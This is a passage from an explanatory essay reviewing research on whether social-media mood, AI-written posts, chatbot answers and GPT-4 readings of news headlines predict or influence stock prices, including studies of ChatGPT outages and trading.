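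That is weaker evidence than it seems. If no mood were linked to the Dow and the tests were independent, about five of the 49 would still pass, and there would be about a one-in-five chance of seven or more passing. The tests also overlap, because each longer lag includes all the days in the shorter ones, so the five results for calm are not five separate confirmations.

In a separate test, which produced the paper's most famous number, Bollen and colleagues trained a neural network on data up to 28 November and used it to predict whether the Dow would rise or fall on each of the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. Given the Dow's values and calm scores from the previous three days, it was right on 13 days, or 86.7 percent. One passage of the paper gives 87.6 percent instead, and Bloomberg repeated that figure.

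The same network got 11 of the 15 days right with no mood data, so the evidence for calm is only two more correct days. A forecaster with a true success rate of 11 in 15 would get at least 13 of 15 days right by luck about 19 percent of the time. Calm was also the best of eight combinations of inputs tested, and the worst got only seven days right.

Even if the link between the calm score and share prices was genuine, the score could not have influenced prices in 2008, because Bollen and colleagues calculated it afterwards and no investor could have traded on it. The link would have had to reflect anticipation or a common driver, such as worries about the economy that appeared in tweets before they affected share prices. Bollen and colleagues wrote that their results did not show the mechanism. They also pointed out a large miss on 13 October 2008, when the Dow surged after the announcement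 of a bank bailout while calm stayed flat.

### The retest on the same months

Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, bought the tweets containing the same phrases from Twitter. Users had since deleted some, but about 90 percent of the original data remained. GPOMS was proprietary, and the original team did not respond meaningfully to requests for help, so Lachanski and Pav built their own scores from lists of calm and anxious words. They focused on the score whose graph looked most like the published graph of calm.

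On the original dates, they partly reproduced the result. Their score was statistically significant at the 10 percent level for all five lag lengths they tried, with p-values between 0.029 and 0.084. They had deliberately made significance easier to reach by trying several ways of handling weekend tweets and reporting the lowest p-value. But the details differed from the original: their score was significant with a lag of one day, where the original was not, and its estimated effect switched between positive and negative from one day to the next.

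Bollen and colleagues left out tweets from 2007 and early 2008 without explaining why. When Lachanski and Pav added tweets going back to July 2007, the p-values rose to between 0.126 and 0.294, and none of the five tests was statistically significant. A stable link should have become clearer with more data. The original period also included four of the ten largest daily moves in the Dow's history, and a few such days can dominate a regression.

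They also tested forecasts on 40 new trading days, from 4 November to the end of 2008. A linear model trained on the longer period correctly predicted the Dow's direction on 24 days without mood data and 25 days with it. A more flexible model was correct on 27 days without mood data and 23 days with it. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The original tests found that calm had no effect on prices the next day but did have one for several days after that. This timing is also odd, because information that the market has missed should start to move prices the next day and change them permanently, while a passing enthusiasm should move prices quickly before they reverse.

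To put the moods on a common scale, Bollen and colleagues compared each day's mood with the average over a window of days before and after it. This may be another flaw, because each score included information from the future. Suppose that calm only responds to the Dow, rising on the days it rises, and that the window covers four days on each side. A jump in the Dow on Tuesday raises Tuesday's calm, which raises the average used for Monday and so lowers Monday's score. Low scores will then tend to come before rises in the Dow, even though calm does not help predict them. Lachanski and Pav calculated that this can create a correlation of about −0.1.

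They could not establish that this error produced the original result. Bollen and colleagues used unscaled data for the neural network but did not say whether the data in their Granger tests were scaled. The error would also make calm appear to precede falls in share prices, whereas Bollen and colleagues described it as preceding rises. Outsiders cannot check the direction because Bollen and colleagues published no coefficients.

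Lachanski and Pav attribute the finding to repeated testing, a text-scoring method flexible enough to fit noise, and journals' tendency to publish striking results. But GPOMS might have detected something that the word lists in their retest missed. They also had too few tweets from after 2008 to check whether mood predicts prices mainly in recessions, as other research suggests the mood of newspaper articles does.

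### The fund that traded on Twitter mood

Derwent Capital Markets, a family-owned London hedge fund, hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and offered investors a fund based on Twitter mood. The fund closed within a year. The company then tried to sell its mood indicators to day traders, and later auctioned its assets for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million. Lachanski and Pav write in one passage that the fund attracted tens of millions of dollars and in another that it attracted several million.

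The closure fits their conclusion. Pav showed in a simulation that a fund able to predict the Dow's direction 86.7 percent of the time would have a Sharpe ratio above 8, far higher than those of published market-timing strategies. The Sharpe ratio is a fund's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of its returns.

The retest is better evidence about the 2008 result than the fund's failure is. Funds close for many reasons, and a signal can stop working once traders learn of it, as happens with other self-defeating forecasts. Lachanski and Pav ruled out the effect of traders learning of the signal by going back to 2008, before anyone could have traded on the paper.

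### Prices that move before sentiment

Bollen and colleagues reported tests in only one direction, from mood to prices. *Market Trend Prediction using Sentiment Analysis* (Mudinas, Zhang and Levene, 2018) tested both directions. The researchers scored nearly 12,000 *Financial Times* articles from April to December 2011 as positive or negative, and compared the scores with price changes in the S&P 500 index of large American companies and in the shares of Apple, Google, HP and JPMorgan. They ran 20 tests in each direction, using two scoring methods and lags of one and two days.

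None of the 20 tests of whether sentiment predicted prices were significant at the 10 percent level. In the other direction, eight of 20 were significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Three of the eight were for the S&P 500 and none were for Apple. The likely explanation is that journalists write about price moves after they happen.

Mudinas and colleagues also looked for a link between specific emotions and share prices, as Bollen and colleagues had. Of the eight emotions they tested for the S&P 500, only sadness came before price changes, and it did so in two of 32 tests, fewer than chance would produce. Several emotions came before price changes at HP and JPMorgan, but none did at Apple or Google. Mudinas and colleagues concluded that any link has to be judged case by case, and noted that daily data could miss effects that last only minutes.

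A link between sentiment and share prices that holds in one period can disappear in the next. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) explains that the same news can push prices in opposite directions depending on economic policy and on what investors already expected. Prominent market participants can also disrupt the relationship. The review warns that a model trained mainly on news from before 2022 is likely to perform poorly on later data.

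### AI-written posts on two platforms

Once chatbots became widely available, AI systems began to write some of the opinions that earlier researchers had measured. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied this on two websites. Seeking Alpha publishes investment articles by paid contributors after editors review them. WallStreetBets is a Reddit forum where anyone can post immediately, and its members like high-risk trades and jokes. It became famous in 2021, when its members helped drive up the share price of the video-game retailer GameStop.

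Their collection of posts starts in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and their main analysis covers December 2022 to December 2024. It includes 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles and 64,848 WallStreetBets posts and comments of more than 50 words, each about a single company.

The researchers identified AI-written text using GPTZero, a commercial detector based on features such as how predictable the wording is. They tested it on 1,000 human-written items from before ChatGPT and on AI-written imitations, and it classified 98 percent correctly. By its estimates, the share of AI text on Seeking Alpha peaked at 13.7 percent in late 2023 and fell to about 3 percent after the site banned it. On WallStreetBets, the share rose slowly to about 7 percent by the end of 2024.

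Even a good detector's flags are often wrong when AI text is rare. If AI wrote 3 percent of posts, and a detector caught 95 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human posts, about a quarter of the flagged posts would be human. Errors may be more common on WallStreetBets because the typical item in the sample had only 79 words. Random errors would tend to hide differences between AI and human posts rather than create them.

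The two sites showed nearly opposite patterns:

| | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| When authors used AI more | When covering an unfamiliar company, or one with little news | After heavy buying by individual investors |
| Readers' comments after AI posts | Less disagreement | Closer to the mood of the post |
| Did bullish AI posts precede higher returns? | Yes, over the next week | No |
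| Trading after AI posts | Smaller gap between buying and selling prices | More trading and larger price swings |
| Odds of an extreme price jump | 28.5 percent lower (weak evidence) | 44 percent higher |

On Seeking Alpha, a rise of one standard deviation in an article's bullishness was followed by a return about 20 basis points (0.20 percentage points) higher over the next week if AI had written the article, and about 15 basis points lower if a human had, a difference of 35 basis points. The gain after bullish AI articles did not significantly reverse over the following five trading days.

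The poor record of human authors contrasts with earlier research, which found that Seeking Alpha articles predicted returns. Hirshleifer and colleagues link the change to evidence that social media signals lost value after the GameStop episode.

On WallStreetBets, AI use was 44 to 55 percent higher than average after three days of unusually heavy buying by individual investors. AI text was rare, so this was an increase of only 1.6 to 2 percentage points. Over the five trading days after an AI post, trading volume and volatility rose, and the odds of a "lottery event" rose by 44 percent. Hirshleifer and colleagues use this term for a stock's largest daily gain in a month when that gain is also among the biggest in the market. Human-written posts had no significant link with lottery events.

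In the 2026 version of the paper, Hirshleifer and colleagues add that AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha leaned towards analysis and credibility, while those on WallStreetBets were associated with emotional content.

### Anticipation on one site, influence on the other?

The Seeking Alpha pattern looks like anticipation because authors used AI where information was scarce, their opinions correctly predicted the direction of prices, and prices kept their gains. But ten trading days is a short time to look for a reversal.

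It is also unclear whether the foresight came from the AI or from the person using it. GPTZero estimates whether AI wrote the text, which doesn't establish where the idea came from. An experienced investor might spot an undervalued company and ask a chatbot to draft the article. The analysis of returns adjusts for differences between companies and between days, but not between authors. If better investors adopted AI sooner, their articles would predict returns better even if AI added nothing.

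Readers may also have contributed to the gain. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that prices adjusted as investors absorbed the information, either from the article itself or from later news. If investors acted on the article, it influenced the price, even if it was right about the company. Suppose a company's shares are worth 2 percent more than their price, and the market would discover this in three months. If an article persuades investors to buy this week, the gain comes earlier but the price ends up the same, so a test for reversal would not detect the article's influence.

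Seeking Alpha's editors could separate these effects by delaying a random selection of finished articles by a week. If the shares rose just as much during the delay, the articles would have anticipated the rise or shared a cause with it. If the shares rose only after publication, readers' reactions would be the cause. The site's ban on AI text offered a less controlled comparison but left few AI articles to study. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that the links between AI use, unfamiliar companies and reader disagreement came mainly from articles published before the ban, and that the later sample was probably too small to show much.

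It is easier to imagine AI posts on WallStreetBets influencing the market. The mood of comments followed the mood of AI posts at least twice as strongly as it followed that of human posts, where the link was weak. If excited readers then bought the shares, their trades could have produced the extra volume and the sudden price jumps. There was little sign that AI posts anticipated the market, since their bullishness did not predict whether prices would rise or fall.

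However, heavy buying came before the AI posts. A stock that is attracting many buyers is likely to have more posts, more trading and larger price swings over the next few days, whatever anyone writes about it. The earlier buying may therefore have led to both the AI posts and the trading and price swings that followed. Hirshleifer and colleagues controlled for a company's recent news, the number of posts about it, and its return and volatility over the past month, but they list no control for buying in the days just before the post.

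Unlike AI posts, human posts did not precede price jumps. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which any crowd of interested investors produces both posts and jumps. But authors may turn to AI at particular moments, such as when excitement is greatest or when they want to write a longer post. The evidence is also more limited than the size of the dataset suggests, because only 0.18 percent of the company-day combinations in the WallStreetBets sample, or roughly 1,200, included an AI post.

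On both sites, authors chose which companies to write about, when to post and whether to use AI. Any of those choices could depend on something that also affects the share price. The data therefore show that AI posts on the two sites were followed by different market outcomes, but not how much the posts contributed to those outcomes.

### Whether chatbots echo investors or lead them

Far more people ask chatbots about shares than use chatbots to publish articles. If the answers repeat what investors already believe, a match between the answers and later prices reflects knowledge or moods already in the market. But a chatbot could move prices in a direction they would not otherwise have taken if its answers differ from investors' views and people act on those answers.

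Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs*, asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from 2023, to reply to WallStreetBets posts about individual companies. They then compared its replies with the ones that human users had written at the time.

A language model estimated the probability that the share price would rise, first from the post alone and then from the post with a reply. The change between the two estimates measured the reply's effect. The chatbot's replies raised the probability by 0.03 on average, while human replies lowered it by 0.23. A reader who consulted the chatbot instead of the forum would therefore have received a much more optimistic response.

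The chatbot was more optimistic than human commenters even about pessimistic posts, so it was not only echoing its users. Telling it to answer as a professional investor reduced the gap by only 14 percent. A version of the model without assistant training was less optimistic, so Balasubramaniam and colleagues attribute part of the optimism to that training. The result may not hold for current chatbots, which are much larger and were trained differently.

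The combined tone of a post and its AI reply was also positively linked to returns over the next one to five days, but the link faded by ten days. No investor saw these replies, which the researchers generated years after many of the posts, so the replies could not have influenced prices. The link may come from information in the original posts, from news that appeared at the same time, or from the posts' effect on their readers. It was weaker for posts matched to returns from the following day onwards, which suggests some of it reflected price moves already under way.

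Other evidence suggests that AI forecasts echo recent prices. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model forecast monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500. The model predicted higher returns for shares that had recently risen, a pattern that earlier researchers had documented in human investors. If many people followed such forecasts, they would tend to buy shares that were already rising.

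The largest record of real chatbot conversations comes from China. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.7 million questions about shares that users put to one of its largest chatbot services in the first half of 2024. Activity rose around company announcements, but it surged only once those events had made headlines, according to CUHK Business School's article about the research, *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*. Most users seem to have heard the news before they consulted the chatbot.

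When the chatbot gave a positive answer about a stock and users found it useful, the stock tended to have a higher return that day. The link was stronger when users gave the answer a thumbs-up or shared it. Wu Fan, one of the researchers, thinks this is mainly because the chatbot "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". But Wu also says that users who trust an answer may act on it, and that their combined interest could push the price up.

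Same-day returns cannot show whether the chatbot's answer or the price move came first. A share might rise in the morning, leading the chatbot to give a favourable answer at noon. Users might also be more likely to rate an answer favourably after seeing the price rise. CUHK Business School reports that users kept coming back when earlier answers had matched the market, so a chatbot that happened to be right could gain a larger audience for its next answer. Exact times for each question, answer, rating and trade would help establish the order, but a common cause such as breaking news could still have prompted all of them.

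A chatbot that only repeats popular opinion can still influence the market. If it draws in people who would otherwise have stayed out, it adds buyers without adding information. *The Double-Edged Mind* describes an online experiment that tested part of this process by giving 374 participants access to a chatbot, an ordinary search engine or no extra source. Those with a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to remain invested. The study also links chatbots to a stronger tendency to seek confirmation of existing views. Because the researchers controlled who had access, the experiment is better evidence that chatbots influence investors than a match between chatbot answers and returns would be, but it does not show how far those investors' decisions move prices.

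## ChatGPT's reading of news headlines and the returns that shrank with use

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested whether a chatbot's reading of news headlines predicts share prices. In the October 2025 version, a trading strategy that followed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 earned high returns before costs, but its performance fell in each successive period. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors' growing use of language models explains part of the fall. If so, GPT-4 was still right about what the news meant for each company, but its forecasts of returns became self-defeating as more investors traded on similar ones.

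### How GPT-4 scored the headlines

The researchers matched 159,137 headlines, published between October 2021 and May 2024, to 4,123 US companies. About two-thirds came from press releases and the rest from news articles. The researchers left out repeats of old news and headlines that only reported a move in the share price.

The researchers told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They scored "yes" (good) as 1, "no" (bad) as −1 and "unknown" as 0. One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of its rival Humana. A commercial scoring tool rated this as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders would lose the premium a buyer might have paid.

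OpenAI trained this version of GPT-4 on text up to September 2021. A model trained on text written after a headline might recall what happened to the company instead of predicting it from the headline, so only headlines from after the cutoff give a fair test. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) applies the same rule to a Llama model with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and treats 2024 as the period in which recall cannot help.

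OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the researchers scored the headlines from before that date after the fact. Like the Twitter calm scores for 2008, those scores could not have moved prices at the time.

### The jump at the opening and the drift afterwards

Four-fifths of the headlines came out while the stock market was closed. For these, Lopez-Lira and Tang split the price move into an initial reaction, from the previous day's close to the next opening, and a drift, from that opening to that day's close. Their test portfolio bought shares in companies with good scores and sold short those with bad scores. Selling short means selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls.

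Measured over the initial reaction, the portfolio gained on 93 percent of days, by an average of 3.06 percent. For headlines published during trading hours, it gained on 89 percent of days. These figures are for whole portfolios, in which errors on individual companies largely cancel out. The overnight portfolio held about 89 companies a day. If GPT-4 predicted each of 89 independent moves correctly only 58 percent of the time, it would still be right about most of them on about 94 percent of days.

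Nobody could have earned the 3.06 percent without knowing the news before it came out, because the price had already moved by the time the market opened. The initial reaction therefore shows that GPT-4 and investors read the news in the same way, but not that GPT-4's reading could have given them information they lacked.

A reader of the headline could trade only on the drift. It averaged 0.34 percent on the first day, with gains on 58 percent of days, and another 0.19 percent on the second, then stopped. Without trading costs, the strategy would have returned about 700 percent over the period. But it replaced almost all its holdings every day, so a cost of about 0.18 percent for each purchase and sale would have erased the profit.

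### Small companies and bad news

The drift was strongest for bad news about small companies. When GPT-4 gave a bad score to a company in the smallest third by market value, its shares fell 2.33 percent by the opening and another 0.70 percent during the day. Shares in the largest third fell 1.12 percent by the opening and then recovered slightly. A portfolio that gave larger companies more weight had a Sharpe ratio of 0.56, compared with 2.97 for one that weighted all companies equally.

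The speed of the price response also depended on the type of news. After earnings announcements, prices moved 3.4 percent in the direction of GPT-4's score by the opening and did not drift significantly afterward. After reports of share trades by company insiders, they moved 0.7 percent by the opening and another 0.26 percent during the day. Lopez-Lira and Tang infer that investors absorb plain figures at once but take longer to absorb news that needs interpretation.

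### How use removes the delay

The paper explains the drift with a model of two kinds of trader. Attentive traders understand most of a news story immediately, while inattentive traders understand part of it at first and the rest later. The price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by the size of each group and by how confident its members are.

Suppose a share trades at $100 when good news makes it worth $104. Attentive traders, who have 40 percent of the weight in setting the price, value it at $104. Inattentive traders absorb only half the news and value it at $102. The price opens at 0.4 × 104 + 0.6 × 102 = $102.80, then rises by $1.20 as the inattentive traders catch up. Attentive traders do not close the gap at once, because random trading by others could push the price the wrong way before it corrects.

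Now let some inattentive traders consult a language model that values the share at $104. If the weights stay the same, the drift shrinks as more of them do so:

| Inattentive traders using the model | Opening price | Later drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | $102.80 | $1.20 |
| Half | $103.40 | $0.60 |
| All | $104.00 | $0 |

The statement "this news makes the company worth $104" is correct in every row, but "the share will rise by $1.20 after the opening" is correct only in the first. Use of the signal has moved the gain from the drift after the opening, which traders can capture, to the jump at the opening, which nobody can trade. This explanation can be tested, because if it is right, the jump should grow as the drift shrinks.

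### Why some drift can survive

The argument that public forecasts of returns cannot last is often called the no-arbitrage argument, but strict no-arbitrage rules out only profits without risk. The GPT-4 strategy failed to make money on 42 percent of days, so it breaks no such rule. Noguer i Alonso separates that rule from a claim about competition, which can be written as:

net gain = expected extra return − trading costs − price impact − cost of capital

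Price impact is the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price. As traders act on a signal, their orders reduce its expected return until the last trader able to use it makes no net gain.

In the example above, suppose that buying at the opening and selling later costs 30 cents a share. Traders who believe a published forecast of a $1.20 rise will buy until only about 30 cents of the rise is left, which makes the forecast wrong. A forecast of 30 cents can come true because it gives nobody a reason to trade. The self-consistent forecast of the drift is therefore roughly equal to the cost of trading on it.

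Competition can't remove all predictability either. Noguer i Alonso repeats a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that if nobody could gain by predicting prices, nobody would pay to gather information, and prices would stop reflecting it. By this argument, drift can persist where trading is expensive. That fits the GPT-4 results, since small companies' shares are costly to trade and short selling brings extra fees and restrictions.

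### Could the decline be luck?

Lopez-Lira and Tang report the strategy's Sharpe ratio for four periods. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly √(252/n), where n is the number of trading days observed and 252 is the number in a year.

| Period | Trading days | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 64 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 251 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
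| 2023 | 250 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 105 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

A straight line fitted to these figures falls by about 1.8 a year. If the true ratio had never changed, a slope at least that steep, up or down, would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. But much of the evidence of a decline comes from the 64 days of 2021. Without them, the slope is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

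The dates also fit the explanation poorly. The largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that GPT-3.5 appeared in March 2022 and that other researchers found asset managers' use of generative AI rose sharply that year. This use could explain some of the drop, but no trader had GPT-4 in 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang call their evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions could have contributed.

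### Market conditions and faster traders

The general direction of the market is unlikely to explain the strategy's returns, because five standard factors, including the overall market and company size, accounted for only 0.5 percent of the variation in them. A change in how quickly investors react is harder to rule out. Investors may have absorbed bad news more slowly in late 2021 than in 2024 for reasons unconnected with AI, and the link between news sentiment and returns has shifted with conditions before.

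Conventional trading firms are a more serious rival explanation for the shrinking drift, because faster news-reading software of any kind would have the same effect. Such software could have been built before ChatGPT. A drift strategy using DistilBART-MNLI, a small language model that anyone could download from September 2020, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.26. With the smallest companies excluded, its ratio was 2.95, slightly higher than GPT-4's 2.77.

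The paper's breakdown by topic suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. The drift was clear after both insider dealing and dividend announcements, at 26 and 22 basis points, but GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 at predicting it by 14 basis points for insider dealing and only 1 for dividends. If GPT-4's release caused the decline, the drift should have shrunk more after March 2023 for insider dealing than for dividends. If trading firms simply became faster, it should have shrunk for both. Days when ChatGPT stopped working provide another test, because an outage removes the tool without changing the news.

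### Separating luck from use

McLean and Pontiff (2016) devised a general method for this problem in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*. They collected 97 characteristics, such as company size and recent returns, that 80 academic studies had linked to later share returns. For each characteristic, they measured the return from buying shares in the fifth of companies with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. They compared these returns across three periods: the months covered by the study's data, the months between the end of that data and publication, and the months after publication.

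The period between the end of the original data and publication, which averaged 56 months, makes it possible to separate luck from the effect of traders learning about a result. If the result was partly luck, returns should fall as soon as the original data end, because luck does not carry over to new data. If traders learn about the result from the journal, returns should fall further after publication.

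Returns averaged 58.2 basis points a month in the original data. They were 26 percent lower (15.0 basis points) in the middle period and 58 percent lower (33.7 basis points) after publication. Some traders probably read drafts before publication, so luck can explain at most 26 percentage points of the fall. The remaining 32 are a minimum estimate of the effect of publication.

McLean and Pontiff also tested the other explanations. Trading became cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced all such returns. But returns after publication were still 53 percent lower when they compared each strategy only with others in the same month to remove any general trend. Trading in the affected shares rose after publication, as did short selling of companies identified in a study as poor investments. Returns also stayed higher where shares were risky or costly to trade. Luck would not explain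 that pattern, which is what we would expect if traders stopped using a strategy once its costs exceeded its gains.

GPT-4 has something like a middle period between its training cutoff in September 2021 and its release in March 2023, when the model could not have learned the outcomes in training or influenced them. The Sharpe ratio, weighted by trading days, averaged about 4.3 in 2021 and 2022 and about 2.0 in 2023 and 2024. This fall of just over half resembles the effect that McLean and Pontiff measured.

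The resemblance is weak evidence. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors, and it comes from one signal, so luck could matter more than in an average over 97 signals. Measuring luck separately requires a period after the result was fixed but before the tool was available. There was almost no such period, because Lopez-Lira and Tang released their first draft on 6 April 2023, three weeks after GPT-4 came out.

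### Whether the signals still pay

The strictest recent test found no remaining signal that traders could use in large companies. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave several language models news about companies in the S&P 500 from January to July 2026. They fixed their hypotheses and trading rules before looking at the test results. Each day they correlated the models' ranking of the companies with a ranking of the same companies by price move, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

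For overnight price moves, the correlations of the three commercial models lay between 0.074 and 0.077. Once the market had opened, their rankings had almost no relation to how prices moved. No trading strategy in the plan gave credible profits after costs. A model the team had trained showed a promising correlation of 0.065 with the whole day's move in late 2025, but this fell to 0.020 in the 2026 test.

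The commercial models came out in October 2026, so they may have been trained on text from the test period. The researchers hid company names, but in a separate check the models still identified the right company out of four in 62 to 74 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for guesses that ignored the text. Training on later events should have helped them predict the move after the opening, so their failure to predict it is more convincing. The study does not settle whether someone could profit before the opening, because the models were given the news at 9:15, more than five hours after early trading starts at 4:00.

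This result fits the idea that investors now absorb news faster, but it doesn't show that the drift has declined, because the largest third of companies in Lopez-Lira and Tang's data already had almost no drift between 2021 and 2024. Testing whether the drift has disappeared would require data on small companies.

*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) covered a wider range of companies and reached the opposite conclusion. Kirtac trained Meta's Llama 3 on financial news and tested it on articles from June 2024 to January 2026. The strategy remained profitable after costs of 5 basis points a trade, and the model correctly predicted the direction of 79 percent of three-day returns, measured against a benchmark.

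That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the other studies, in which even a portfolio of dozens of companies gained on only 58 percent of days. One possible reason is that, for news published before the opening, the study counts the first day's return. The standard daily returns in its database run from one close to the next, so they include the overnight jump that nobody could trade on. The study also reports conflicting figures. It lists a word-list method as 50.3 percent accurate overall, but 51.1 percent on rises and 52.4 percent on falls, and an overall rate cannot be lower than both of its parts.

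*Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), by five of the researchers behind the S&P 500 test, found that, across about 3,000 US companies, most of the price reaction to news came on or before the day of publication. It also used placebo comparisons to show that price moves after news can be mistaken for a delayed reaction. A convincing test on small companies would need such a comparison, and would have to measure returns only from the time a reader of the news could have traded.

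## What happened to trading when ChatGPT went down

ChatGPT sometimes fails for an hour or two while the stock market is open. Companies keep releasing news and investors keep trading, but investors who rely on the chatbot lose its answers. If the outage is unrelated to the market, it creates a natural experiment. Comparing trading during the outage with trading at similar times then shows how access to ChatGPT affects trading.

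### What an outage can identify

Researchers can use an outage to estimate the effect of ChatGPT being available, averaged over all the answers users would have received, but not the effect of any particular forecast. Suppose ChatGPT would have favoured 50 companies and disfavoured 50 others, and its users would have moved each share price by 0.2 percent in the direction of the answer. The average return across the 100 shares would be the same with or without the outage, because the rises and falls would cancel out. Researchers have therefore concentrated on trading volume, the size of price moves and how closely shares move together.

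Researchers can use outages to measure the influence of forecasts if they know what the chatbot would have answered, which they can reconstruct afterwards by giving the same headlines to the same model. In the earlier example, anticipation contributed 0.3 to the slope of returns on the signal and influence contributed 0.2, so an outage would remove the influence and lower the slope from 0.5 to 0.3. About 200 independent observations from outages would give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 0.3 from 0.5, but shares trading during the same outage are not independent. If users switch to another chatbot, the fall in the slope will understate the influence of chatbots in general.

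An outage also interrupts work that has nothing to do with forecasts. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) matched a registry of 5,868 AI outages with records from Ethereum, a public ledger on which anyone can run trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of its usual level, while programs already running traded as before. Share trading could likewise fall during an outage partly because people can't use AI to write code or reports.

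### Eight outages in 2023

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading volume fell significantly when ChatGPT went down during US trading hours (*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*). Two articles from Singapore Management University, where they did the research, describe eight major outages between February and August 2023 but give different figures for the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at about 10 percent of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at about 6 percent.

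The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Chong reports that trading volume dropped only after an outage had lasted about 30 minutes. If investors had been using ChatGPT to place orders, trading should have dropped at once. The delay makes more sense if they were using it to make sense of news before deciding what to do. The drop was also larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for those with more shares held by institutions that trade frequently.

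Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found signs that informed trading had declined. When someone who knows good news buys a share, the price tends to rise and stay up, because other traders infer that the buyer knew something. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, lose money to better-informed traders and protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. During the outages, trades moved prices less and returns varied less. The working paper (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) also reports that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. One would expect all three changes if better-informed traders had temporarily left the market.

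The researchers also used the fall in each company's trading volume to measure how much its investors relied on ChatGPT. They found that companies whose investors relied on it more had share prices that contained more information about the company in the long run. This finding is less certain than the fall in volume because it compares companies that differ in other ways. Investors may prefer to use ChatGPT on companies whose prices were already becoming more informative.

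### Twenty-one outages and individual investors

In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) examined 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 and reached a much less favourable view of ChatGPT. She compared trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same shares at the same time on the five previous trading days. Her sample covers 2,340 companies with many individual (retail) investors. She identified retail trades by the fractions of a cent that brokers typically add to or take off their customers' prices.

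| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Effect of a trade on the price | −15% |
| Effective gap between buying and selling prices | −4.4% |
| Volatility within five minutes | −9% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared across an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared across the market | −27.5% |

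Shares also moved together less during outages. A standard way to measure this is to calculate how much of the variance in returns is explained by the first principal component, the single pattern of movement that explains the most. Across the market, it explained 17.0 percent at the comparison times and 11.4 percent during outages, a fall of 5.6 percentage points. Within industries, the percentage explained fell by 6.7 points.

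Her explanation is that ChatGPT aligns investors' errors. It builds on a 1991 argument by the economist Richard Thaler and two colleagues that individual mistakes do little harm to a market as long as they are independent. Suppose that each of n investors misjudges a share's value with an error of variance 1, and that any two investors' errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average error = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

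If 10,000 investors make uncorrelated errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.01. A correlation of 0.01 between their errors raises that to 0.10, and adding more investors barely reduces it. If ChatGPT gives millions of people similar answers, even a weak influence on each of them could move prices.

She also found that retail investors were more likely to trade against overnight price moves during outages, buying what had fallen and selling what had risen. Such trading makes it easier for others to buy and sell. She thinks ChatGPT normally discourages it by drawing people's attention to the same signals.

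### How firm the retail results are

The outages look unrelated to the market. He found causes for 11 of the 21, including software bugs, database problems and a power failure at a data centre. An outage caused by a rush of users after important news would be a bigger problem, but it would probably coincide with heavy trading and so hide a fall in volume.

As a check, she repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier. Retail volume and the number of trades still appeared to fall, by about half as much as in the real outages. Neither fall was statistically significant, but part of the real drop could still be ordinary variation between days. The false effect was about a third of the real one for volatility and zero for the effective gap between buying and selling prices, so the check is more reassuring for those two measures.

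The comparison days are a bigger worry. Her 1.56 million observations come from only 21 outages, so a few unusual days could change the results. The outage of 26 December 2024 ran from 2 pm to 4 pm on a quiet day after Christmas. One of its comparison days was 18 December, when the Federal Reserve signalled at 2 pm that it would cut interest rates less than investors had hoped, and the S&P 500 ended the day down almost 3 percent. Shares fall together after such an announcement, so the later outage would look calm by comparison whatever ChatGPT's users did. The outage of 20 March 2023 has comparison days in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Her check for economic announcements removed four other outages but kept both of these. Some dates have the opposite effect, such as 21 February 2023, when the longest outage fell on a day the S&P 500 lost 2 percent. Repeating the analysis with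 each outage left out in turn would show how much the results depend on any one of them.

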